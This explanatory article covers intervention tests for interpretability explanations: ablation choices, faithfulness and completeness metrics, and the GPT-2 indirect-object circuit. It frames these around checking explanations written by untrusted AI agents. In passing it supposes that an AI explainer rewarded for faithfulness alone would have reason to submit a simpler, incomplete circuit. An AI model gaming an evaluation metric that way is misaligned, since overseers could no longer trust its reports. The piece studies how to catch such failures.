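# Causal intervention tests of AI-written explanations of neural networks

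## What an intervention test checks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. When a network completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", it uses numerical weights adjusted during training to compute a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. Because the network contains no written procedure for this, researchers study the activations and propose an *explanation*, which is a claim about which parts of the network produce a behaviour and what each part does. They usually check an explanation with an *intervention test*, in which they replace some of the activations while the network is running and compare the resulting behaviour with what the explanation predicts.

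Until recently, people wrote most explanations. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research objected that to judge an explanation, a reader had to understand both it and the network's behaviour in depth, and then rely on personal judgement. It proposed a mechanical check instead. It listed AI-assisted explanation as one use, in which developers train a model to write explanations that score well. Language-model agents now write explanations, and the one in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also tests those it proposes.

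Redwood Research warned that its intervention test might fail to reject an explanation that was false or incomplete in some important way, so passing the test doesn't settle whether to believe the explanation. By contrast, if someone gives you the factors of a large number, you can check them by multiplying, without trusting that person. If intervention tests were as conclusive, researchers could use them to decide whether to believe an explanation written by an untrusted AI.

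### Components, circuits and three kinds of claim

Nearly all the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. Attention heads copy information from one position to another, and MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately. No layer overwrites the vector; each one adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer $\ell$ (in slightly fuller notation) as

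$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ stands for the input tokens and every other term is the output of one attention or MLP layer. An attention layer's output is in turn the sum of its heads' outputs. The running total is the *residual stream*, which every part of the network reads from and writes to. After the last layer the network converts the total into one score, a *logit*, for each token that could come next, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

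Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can replace the term that one head contributed with a different one. Everything later in the network takes the altered stream as input, so one replacement can change many later terms. A *component* is a part of the network whose contribution can be replaced in this way, usually an attention head or an MLP layer. A *circuit* is the set of components, and the connections between them, that an explainer (a person, a search algorithm or a language-model agent) credits with the behaviour. Everything outside the circuit is its *complement*.

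*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. One example program outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input x a c x, the right outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has an attention layer, an MLP, a second attention layer and a second MLP. The first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing. The first MLP marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, and the second attention layer averages the marks up to the current position.

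An explainer can make three kinds of claim about this network:

- where the computation happens: in the first MLP and the second attention layer;
- what information flows: the MLP passes on a yes or no for each token;
- what each component does: the MLP compares the token with x, and the attention layer takes an average.

Replacing the MLP's marks with others changes the output, which supports the explanation's claim about where the computation happens. But the output would also change if the attention layer counted the marks instead of averaging them. To distinguish averaging from counting, the explainer has to predict what the new output will be.

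Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the gap between causal relevance and causal role, and illustrate it with a cautionary example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the song recovers after a permanent lesion to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so it was poor evidence of what the region itself computed. Hu and colleagues also distinguish information that a researcher can read out of the activations from information that the network uses. A variable can be present in the activations without affecting the output, and only an intervention can show whether it does.

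### What to put in place of an activation

For the earlier input x a c x, the MLP's marks are 1, 0, 0, 1, and we can replace them in each of the three common ways.

*Zero ablation* sets the marks to 0, and the network outputs 0 everywhere. *Mean ablation* sets each mark to its average over a dataset. If a quarter of the tokens in the dataset are x, the network outputs 1/4 everywhere. *Resample ablation* copies the marks from a run on another input. With a a x c as the donor, the marks become 0, 0, 1, 0 and the outputs 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. (The third output is still right, by luck, which is one reason to average over many pairs of inputs.)

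These replacements test different claims. Redwood Research argued that when an explainer calls a head unimportant, the claim is usually that the head's output carries no relevant information about the current input. The network may still depend on that output having its usual size and spread. Resampling preserves both and breaks only the link to the input, whereas zero and mean ablation can push the network into states it never normally enters. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) are less critical of mean ablation in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They group it with resampling because both delete what varies across the dataset and keep what is constant, and they object mainly to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary point.

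*Activation patching* is the general technique of copying an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *PatchLens* (2026), an account for non-specialists, describes it as three runs. In the first, the network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter saves its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one saved from the first run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

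The choice of the other prompt determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with variations on the Colosseum prompt. Patching from an Italian version finds where the network stores the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, and patching between "the city of" and "the country of" finds the parts that select which fact to recall. The experiment can't detect components that respond identically to both prompts, even if the behaviour depends heavily on them.

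### Breaking a run and restoring one

Researchers usually write the prompts in pairs. The model shows the behaviour on the *clean* prompt. The *corrupted* prompt is a near copy, altered so that the right answer changes or disappears. If copying a corrupted activation into the clean run breaks the behaviour, the component was necessary. If copying a clean activation into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, the component was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction noising and the second denoising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric.

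The example has two components, A and B, that feed a third, which sets the output. Here, 1 stands for a component's value on the clean prompt and 0 for its value on the corrupted one.

| Run | A | B | Output if the rule is A OR B | Output if the rule is A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A broken | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

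Suppose a network produces a behaviour if either component A or component B works (OR). Breaking A alone changes nothing, because B still works, but if both are broken, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both components (AND), breaking A removes it, and restoring A alone when both are broken has no effect. An experimenter who only breaks components one at a time in clean runs will therefore wrongly conclude that neither A nor B contributes in the OR network. Real language models contain arrangements like this, with backup attention heads that take over when the usual one fails.

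Restoring activations can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already includes the information the head copied, so the head appears to play no part. The experiment finds a set of components sufficient to restore the behaviour, which can be much smaller than the full circuit.

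The obvious remedy for the OR case is to break both components at once. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out how much an experimenter misses by never doing so. Suppose A feeds B, and B's value $b$ follows A's value $a$ along a straight line, $b = ma + c$. Patching A moves the pair along that line. Patching B leaves A at its clean value $a_0$. The term

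$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero in every state that either experiment reaches, so two explanations that differ only by a multiple of it fit all the measurements equally well. If the candidate explanations are polynomials of degree three or less in $a$ and $b$, each has ten coefficients, and one-at-a-time patching fixes only seven independent combinations of them. That leaves 30% of the possibilities undetermined. With five components the figure is 71.4%.

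Those figures hold for idealised connections. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, Kadu and colleagues ran the missing double interventions on one pair of connected heads. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The simpler measurements therefore carried over well for that pair, but the double intervention was needed to show this. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

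Experimenters can also break or restore a whole circuit or its complement, which is the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues list four tests. Breaking the circuit in a clean run should remove the behaviour, and restoring the circuit in a corrupted run should bring it back. Breaking the complement in a clean run should preserve the behaviour, and restoring the complement in a corrupted run should not bring it back. Restoring the circuit and breaking the complement both test whether the circuit is enough, but breaking the complement is stricter. When the experimenter pastes clean activations into a corrupted run, clean information can spread from the circuit through the rest of the network, which corrupting the whole complement prevents.

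Testing claims about information flow requires patching single connections between components, or *edges*. Replacing a component's output normally changes it for every later component that reads it, but an experimenter can instead change it for only one of them. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, component A may affect the model's output through component B, or it may do so directly while B merely boosts the signal. Patching whole components gives the same result in both cases, but patching edges can distinguish them.

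### From a score to a verdict

*Faithfulness* is how closely the network's behaviour is preserved when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The most common way to put a number on it starts from the *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Miller and colleagues give the formula as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference with the complement ablated}}{\text{logit difference of the intact network}} \times 100\%$$

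If the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 3 in the intact network and by 2.4 in the ablated network, the circuit is 80% faithful. The score can exceed 100% because some heads reduce this difference, and a circuit that leaves them out can produce a larger difference than the whole network. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that, for this reason, a circuit with only half of the helpful heads can look complete.

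The main alternative is the *KL divergence*, which compares the two networks' probabilities for every possible next token $t$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

$P$ comes from the intact network and $Q$ from the ablated one. The result is 0 when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as they differ more.

Logit difference and KL divergence can give conflicting results. For example, a network with a vocabulary of three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the", might give them logits of 4, 1 and 0 when intact and 1, −2 and 4 after the ablation. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3 both times, so the circuit scores 100% on that measure. But the probability of "Mary" drops from 94% to 5%, and the KL divergence is about 2.9. The right measure depends on what the explanation claims. An explanation of how the network chooses between two names doesn't need to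 predict the probability of "the", but KL divergence penalises it for failing to. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures conflict.

Someone has to set a threshold before any of these numbers counts as a pass or a fail. Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds may have no theoretical basis, and report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. The typical circuit would therefore pass a threshold of 50% but fail one of 90%. The circuit's size also matters, because the entire network, treated as a circuit, is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a circuit that achieves 80% of the performance with 1% of the components to one that achieves 90% with 10%.

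Chance can also make a false claim pass the test when the true value is close to the threshold. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, treat a claim about a circuit as a claim that some quantity exceeds a threshold. In GPT-2 small and five related networks, they took the 14 most influential heads and measured, for all 16,384 subsets, how often transplanting the subset's outputs from another prompt also transplanted the answer. They treated the 2,048 prompt pairs they used as the full population, so they knew exactly which subsets passed a threshold of 90% or 95%. Then they simulated a researcher who scores every candidate on the same 100 prompts and reports those that pass. The simulated researcher asserted false claims close to the threshold 38% of the time.

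The reason is partly sampling error: a true rate of 90% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of three percentage points. The rest is selection, because among many candidates a few will score well by chance. He and colleagues offer a rule for when to stop collecting data that limits the chance of a false assertion. The rule accounts for chance but doesn't settle whether 90% was the right threshold. An AI explainer that tries thousands of candidate circuits against one set of prompts faces the same selection problem, even without any intent to deceive.

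Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, think researchers already read too much into such scores. They audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers regularly used scores such as faithfulness and ablation effects in place of an argument for those assumptions. Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification." A good score shows that an explanation agrees with the test, but a further argument is needed to show that no rival explanation would have agreed as well.

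### Networks with a known answer

A test can err by accepting a wrong explanation, a *false pass*, or by rejecting a right one, a *false fail*. Counting either kind of error requires *known-answer networks*, which are built so that the true circuit is known. The compiled networks of Lindner and colleagues are the clearest example. The compiler gives each variable in the program a separate part of the residual stream. In the network that tracks the letter x, the stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input and two for the marks and the fractions.

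Unlike compiled networks, trained networks store information in shared, overlapping space, and most of their weights are not zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream. The letter-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compiled sorting network also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a match). Compression had apparently changed how the network encoded the position each item should move to, so the program was no longer an exact answer key. The team advises treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

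Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained ordinary-looking networks to match known programs. Of their 86 networks, 85 are based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of a circuit previously described in GPT-2. They first chose which head or MLP would stand for each step of the program. During training, they made the same swap in the program and the network, and penalised the network when the two outputs differed. An earlier version of this method used only that penalty, and components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for any swap outside the circuit that changed the answer. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right output on every validation example.

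Even when the correct circuit is already known, the test result depends on the replacement value. When Gupta and colleagues used mean ablation, only components inside the circuit had an effect. For programs that output a number, they counted a change of 0.05 or more as an effect. When they used zero ablation, components outside the circuit had effects too. They acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely correct, and note that many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable.

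The training procedure may explain how both could be true. The second penalty stops variation in an outside component's output from mattering, but the component can still add a constant that the rest of the network depends on, and zero ablation removes that constant. The result is a false fail if one doesn't count the constant as part of the computation; otherwise, the answer key was incomplete.

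These networks are also tiny, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues expect a method that fails on them to fail on large language models too, but they don't claim that a method that works on them will work on large models. Models trained on ordinary text have no answer key, so researchers have mostly had to compare new explanations with circuits that people worked out by hand.

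## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: one circuit, many scores

The most studied of those hand-made circuits is the one in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". The circuit is so well known that GPT-5 can recite its main parts when asked, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026).

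### The task and the 26 heads

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled with random names, places and objects. On 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject, and the average logit difference was 3.56. A network could do this by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the network's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure, and they sort these heads into seven types.

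| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that copy to produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, pass the signal on and so turn the name movers away from "John" |
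| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" too, but lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names mainly when the regular name movers are ablated |

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. To identify the name movers, they took each head, replaced only its direct contribution to the final logits with the contribution it makes on another prompt, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. They then used the same method to find the heads that influence where the name movers attend, and continued back to the early layers. The replacement prompts kept the template but used three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats in these *ABC prompts*, so they have no right answer.

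Wang and colleagues also tested what some of the heads do. The S-inhibition heads might steer the name movers away from a particular name ("John") or from a particular place in the sentence (wherever "John" first occurred). To separate the two, the team patched in the heads' outputs from prompts in which the name, the position or both had changed. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

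where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both signals reversed the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. Two coefficients fit all six combinations with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference, which is fairly strong evidence about the role of these heads. The better-known score for the circuit, 87%, answers a narrower question: whether the 26 heads are enough.

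### Faithful, complete and minimal

To get that score, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit and measured the average logit difference that remained. They replaced each head's output with its mean over ABC prompts from the same template. A mean over the original prompts would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, since every original prompt repeats a name. They left every MLP running, and GPT-2 small can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so they were testing 26 heads plus all the MLPs.

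Write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference of the circuit and $F(M)$ for that of the whole network. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- *Faithfulness*: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- *Completeness*: the circuit and the network should stay alike when the same heads are missing from both. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small.
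- *Minimality*: every head $v$ in the circuit should make a difference for some choice of $K$, so that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Completeness is meant to detect missing backups. In the earlier OR network, a circuit containing only A is faithful, but if the experimenter removes A from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit fails while the network still works through B.

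The faithfulness gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, or 13%, so the circuit recovered 87% of the network's logit difference. Every head also passed the minimality test, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its normal value. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and subsets made up of a whole type of head gave small gaps. But a search that built a subset one head at a time to maximize the gap found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the intact network's logit difference. The circuit's discoverers acknowledged that it failed this hardest version of their completeness test.

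"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, much better than the full circuit's 0.46, even though testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete. An AI explainer rewarded for faithfulness alone would have had a reason to submit the simpler circuit.

Niels and Iván showed in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that the formal definition of completeness also has a loophole, because removing components can make an incomplete circuit complete. Suppose that one head adds 1 to the logit difference, another subtracts 1 and a third adds 1, for a total of 1. A circuit made of the two helpful heads is incomplete because its total is 2 instead of 1. If the explainer drops one of them, the remaining head matches the network under every ablation that the criterion allows, although the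 network also uses two other heads whose effects cancel out. GPT-2's name movers and negative name movers similarly have opposite effects on the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also had evidence that didn't depend on ablation. If GPT-2 small assigns "John" a lower probability because the name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This supports the broad procedure, though the team admitted that somebody could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

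### Six choices behind the 87%

Miller and colleagues asked how much of the 87% came from the circuit and how much from the way Wang and colleagues had tested it. They listed six choices that every such test involves. Each of the seven earlier papers they reviewed had combined these choices differently.

| Choice | Options | Choice behind the 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, heads and MLPs, or single neurons | Heads |
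| What to ablate | Whole components, single connections, or whole paths from input to output | Whole heads |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled or noise | Mean over ABC prompts |
| Token positions | All, or only those the explanation names | Those the explanation names |
| Direction | Break a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Break a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or its complement | The complement |

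The explanation specifies connections between heads, but the test ablated whole heads. This left every connection between two circuit heads intact, including some that the explanation omits, such as those from the previous-token heads to the name movers. Miller and colleagues also ran the variant that best matches the explanation, in which they ablated every connection outside the circuit. The score rose to nearly 150%, meaning that the circuit separated the two names much more widely than the intact network does.

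Resampling from individual ABC prompts gave a lower score than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when the team ablated whole heads. Ablating at every token position, instead of following the positions in the explanation, also lowered the score.

Scores rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more ABC prompts, and averaging over about four reproduced the 87%. They suspect that the published code mistakenly divided the intended number of prompts among the templates. They think scores rose because an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the network towards particular wrong answers, while a larger average only removes information. If so, this also explains the low scores under resampling, since a resampled value is an average over one prompt.

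The order of the names also mattered. In "John and Mary ... John", the right answer comes second. Researchers call this order BABA, where A is the right answer, and call the order with the right answer first ABBA. The circuit scored consistently higher on BABA prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an odder result for circuits that an automatic method found using prompts in a single order. The circuit from ABBA prompts scored −0.12 on ABBA prompts and 0.20 on BABA prompts, so it did worse on the kind of prompt it came from. The circuit from BABA prompts scored −0.25 and 0.12. These circuits barely work, but they also scored higher on BABA prompts. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), by contrast, found no significant difference between templates for its own GPT-2 circuits on a "hard" measure, which is based on the answers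 a circuit gives rather than the size of the logit difference.

The size of the circuit depends on the direction of the test. When He and colleagues transplanted heads' outputs between prompts, they needed only three heads in GPT-2 small to move the answer at least 90% of the time, and four of the 14 most influential heads for 95%. In the five related networks, which Stanford researchers had trained from different random starting points, two heads were enough for 90%. These results are compatible with the 26-head circuit, because a set of heads that can carry the answer may be much smaller than the full circuit, as in the "Nobel Peace" example.

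### How an average can mislead

Even with all six choices fixed, researchers still have to combine the results from many prompts into one number. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the ratio. Miller and colleagues also tried computing the ratio for each prompt and then averaging the ratios, which gave much higher scores.

Take two prompts with intact logit differences of 4 and 0.5, on which the circuit gives 3 and 1. The ratio of the means is

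$$\frac{(3+1)/2}{(4+0.5)/2} = \frac{2}{2.25} \approx 89\%$$

The ratios for the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, and their mean is 137.5%. The first method is also an average of the two ratios, but it weights each one by the intact logit difference:

$$\frac{4 \times 75\% + 0.5 \times 200\%}{4 + 0.5} \approx 89\%$$

The first method gives little weight to prompts on which the network barely distinguishes the names. The second method, the mean of the ratios, weights all prompts equally, so a few prompts with very small differences in the intact network can dominate the average. If the difference is 0.01 in the intact network and 1 in the circuit, that prompt scores 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found prompts above 10,000%, which makes the mean of the ratios hard to trust, although they consider it the more natural measure.

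The circuit undershoots by 1 on one prompt and overshoots by 0.5 on the other. Averaging lets these errors partly cancel, so neither 89% nor 137.5% describes the two prompts well. The same happened with the real circuit, where scores for individual prompts varied so widely that few came close to 100%, even where the average looked reasonable.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues argued that the scores are fragile and, more boldly, that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit until someone chooses an ablation, because the ablation partly determines the task.

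Their example is the compiled letter-x network, whose second attention layer averages the first MLP's marks. To average over the right tokens, that layer also needs their positions, which it gets through a direct connection from the input. Zero ablation of this connection destroys the position information and makes the output wrong, so the connection counts as part of the true circuit. Resample ablation replaces the position information with that from another input. Since token positions are the same in every input, the replacement changes nothing, and the connection no longer counts as part of the circuit.

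This had already distorted a comparison of three circuit-finding algorithms. Conmy and colleagues had scored them against a reference circuit made with zero ablation, although all three relied on resampling or an approximation to it, and the scores were mediocre. Miller and colleagues made a new reference circuit with resampling and changed two of the algorithms to ablate connections instead of whole components. All three then recovered the reference circuit perfectly, both in GPT-2 and in a compiled network that reverses its input.

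Trained networks have the same problem. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a programming task with paired prompts that share a variable name. Patching between the two prompts can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name, because the name is the same in both. Mean ablation over many pairs does detect it.

For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues suggested zero ablation for studying both how the network decides to output a name and how it chooses between names, and mean ablation for studying only the choice. Readers of their blog post objected that mean ablation over ordinary web text would remove the mechanism for deciding to output a name just as well as zero ablation would, so the dataset matters at least as much as the kind of ablation. The readers also argued that a clear enough question has one correct ablation. Miller and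 colleagues accepted both points.

With those amendments the claim is right, but it covers fewer choices than the six listed. If an explanation names connections and positions, a test of it should ablate connections at those positions. A small averaging set just gives a bad estimate of the mean. Only the choice of which information to remove changes the task, and that information depends on the replacement value and the prompts it comes from.

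The gap between mean and resample ablation over the same prompts is a different matter. Both remove the same information and so set the same task, yet they can give opposite verdicts. Miller and colleagues re-tested a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Ablating the whole network with means left 33% accuracy, which is what guessing would give. Resampling left 0%, because each replacement came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the network towards that sport. The circuit itself also scored 0% under resampling. (Its discoverers had only wanted to locate where the network recalls the fact, so this didn't refute them.)

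Circuits in newer models are no more robust to the choice of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing Python documentation that had been selected by replacing activations with those from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, accuracy fell to zero for a circuit in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B kept 92%.

### Noise, name swaps and probabilities

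The way an experimenter corrupts a prompt should also matter if replacement values can push a network towards wrong answers. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting the second "John": swapping it for "Mary", which gives another normal sentence with the opposite answer, and adding random noise to the vector that represents the word. They then restored one head at a time from the clean run, across 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

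The two methods detected different heads. When effects were measured by the probability of the right answer, swapping names detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and no duplicate-token heads, while adding noise detected two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate-token head. Noise also made one helpful duplicate-token head look harmful. Neither method detected more than one of the three name movers. But when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three.

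They suspected that noise puts the network into states that never occur in normal use, and the name movers' attention supports this. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name, and after a swap they behaved the same way with the names exchanged. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). An experimenter using noise would therefore underestimate the effect of the S-inhibition heads, because the noise had also disrupted the heads that depend on them.

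Zhang and Nanda also found that probability can miss harmful heads because it can't fall below zero. After a name swap, the original right answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Detection required a fall of 0.027, and one of the two negative name movers went undetected because it produced a fall of 0.022. With three unrelated names in the prompt, the starting probability was 0.0005, so neither negative name mover could be detected. Logit difference has no such floor, and it detected both. It is also unaffected by any head that raises the logits of all names equally. Zhang and Nanda recommended name swaps and logit difference for these reasons.

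### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a remedy for replacement values that add false information to the network. If an experimenter replaces a head's output for "Mary" with its output for "Susan", the rest of the network loses the information that the name was "Mary". Li and Janson call this loss *deletion*, and it is what the experimenter wants to measure. But the replacement also causes what they call *spoofing*, because it adds the false information that the name was "Susan", which may conflict with what other heads supply.

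To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. If $M(x)$ is the intact network's output on prompt $x$, and $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component held at the value $a$, the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(x) \,\|\, M_a(x)\big)\right]$$

There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. Because $a^*$ is a constant, it can't carry information about the current prompt, so deletion is still complete. Zero, mean and resample ablation can't do less damage than $a^*$ over the same prompts. Zero and the mean are also constants, and resampling picks constants at random, so its average damage can't be lower than the best constant's.

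On the indirect-object task, optimally ablating the median head or MLP did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, the rest of the damage from each of those three methods was spoofing. More than four-fifths of a typical component's apparent importance under resampling would then be an artefact of the replacement.

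The hand-made circuit's relative performance also depended on the kind of ablation. Under the other kinds, an automatic search found circuits with fewer connections and a KL divergence from the full network 84–85% lower than the hand-made circuit's. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a KL divergence only 29% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, since careful researchers had presumably found the heads that matter. Their argument assumes that the hand-made circuit is good, so using optimal ablation as evidence for that circuit would be circular.

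Optimal ablation is also the most lenient option by design, because the experimenter searches for the replacement that makes the rest of the network work best. This should reduce false fails but may allow more false passes. We can't tell from Li and Janson's comparison whether it does, because nobody knows the correct circuit in GPT-2.

### Prompts on which the circuit fails

Researchers can also test a circuit by looking at individual prompts instead of averages. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) paired each of 1,000 indirect-object prompts with each of 1,000 ABC prompts and resampled everything outside the circuit for all million pairs. The KL divergence between the network and the circuit averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64, compared with about 2.9 in the earlier three-word example. The test was harsh, because the ABC prompts could have different objects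 and places, and KL divergence counts every word in the vocabulary. But in the worst cases, the object was often a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculated that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined the 884 prompts, out of 100,000, on which GPT-2 small itself chooses the wrong name. If the circuit explains how the network chooses, it should make the same mistakes. They scored the circuit under three kinds of ablation, on a scale where 0% faithfulness corresponds to the network with every head ablated.

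| Replacement | Faithfulness | Network's right answers reproduced | Network's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 64.4% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 90.6% | 100.0% | 10.0% |

The 95.6% result under mean ablation fits what Miller and colleagues found about averaging sets, since Zhang and colleagues used 128 ABC prompts per template. Yet under the same ablation, the circuit gave the right name on about 85% of the prompts that the network gets wrong. Under optimal ablation, the circuit had a high faithfulness score but reproduced the fewest of the network's errors. It reproduced more of them under resampling, mainly because resampling made it less accurate in general.

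Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit fails to reproduce most of the network's errors just because they are close calls that any small disturbance would reverse. They compared the errors with prompts that the network gets right by equally narrow margins. Under mean ablation, the circuit reproduced 94.9% of those right answers but only 14.8% of the errors, so narrow margins don't explain the difference.

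They then searched for missing parts and added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. With random additions of a similar structure, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the subject's name, with the same loss of agreement on right answers, raised the share to 20.4%.

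The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed, and many of them depended on the object in the sentence. In "Courtney gave a bone to", for instance, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads had read from "bone" with what they would have read from "snack". Such replacements corrected 107 of the 137 errors. When the team held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore runs through heads that Wang and colleagues had already described, but their description gives the object no role. Their faithfulness score was very unlikely to reveal this omission, because GPT-2 small makes an error on fewer than 1% of the prompts.

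## Backup heads: when the network compensates for the ablation

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit while checking that they hadn't missed any regular name movers. They ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the output and found eight backups. In an intact run, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two copy the subject's name.

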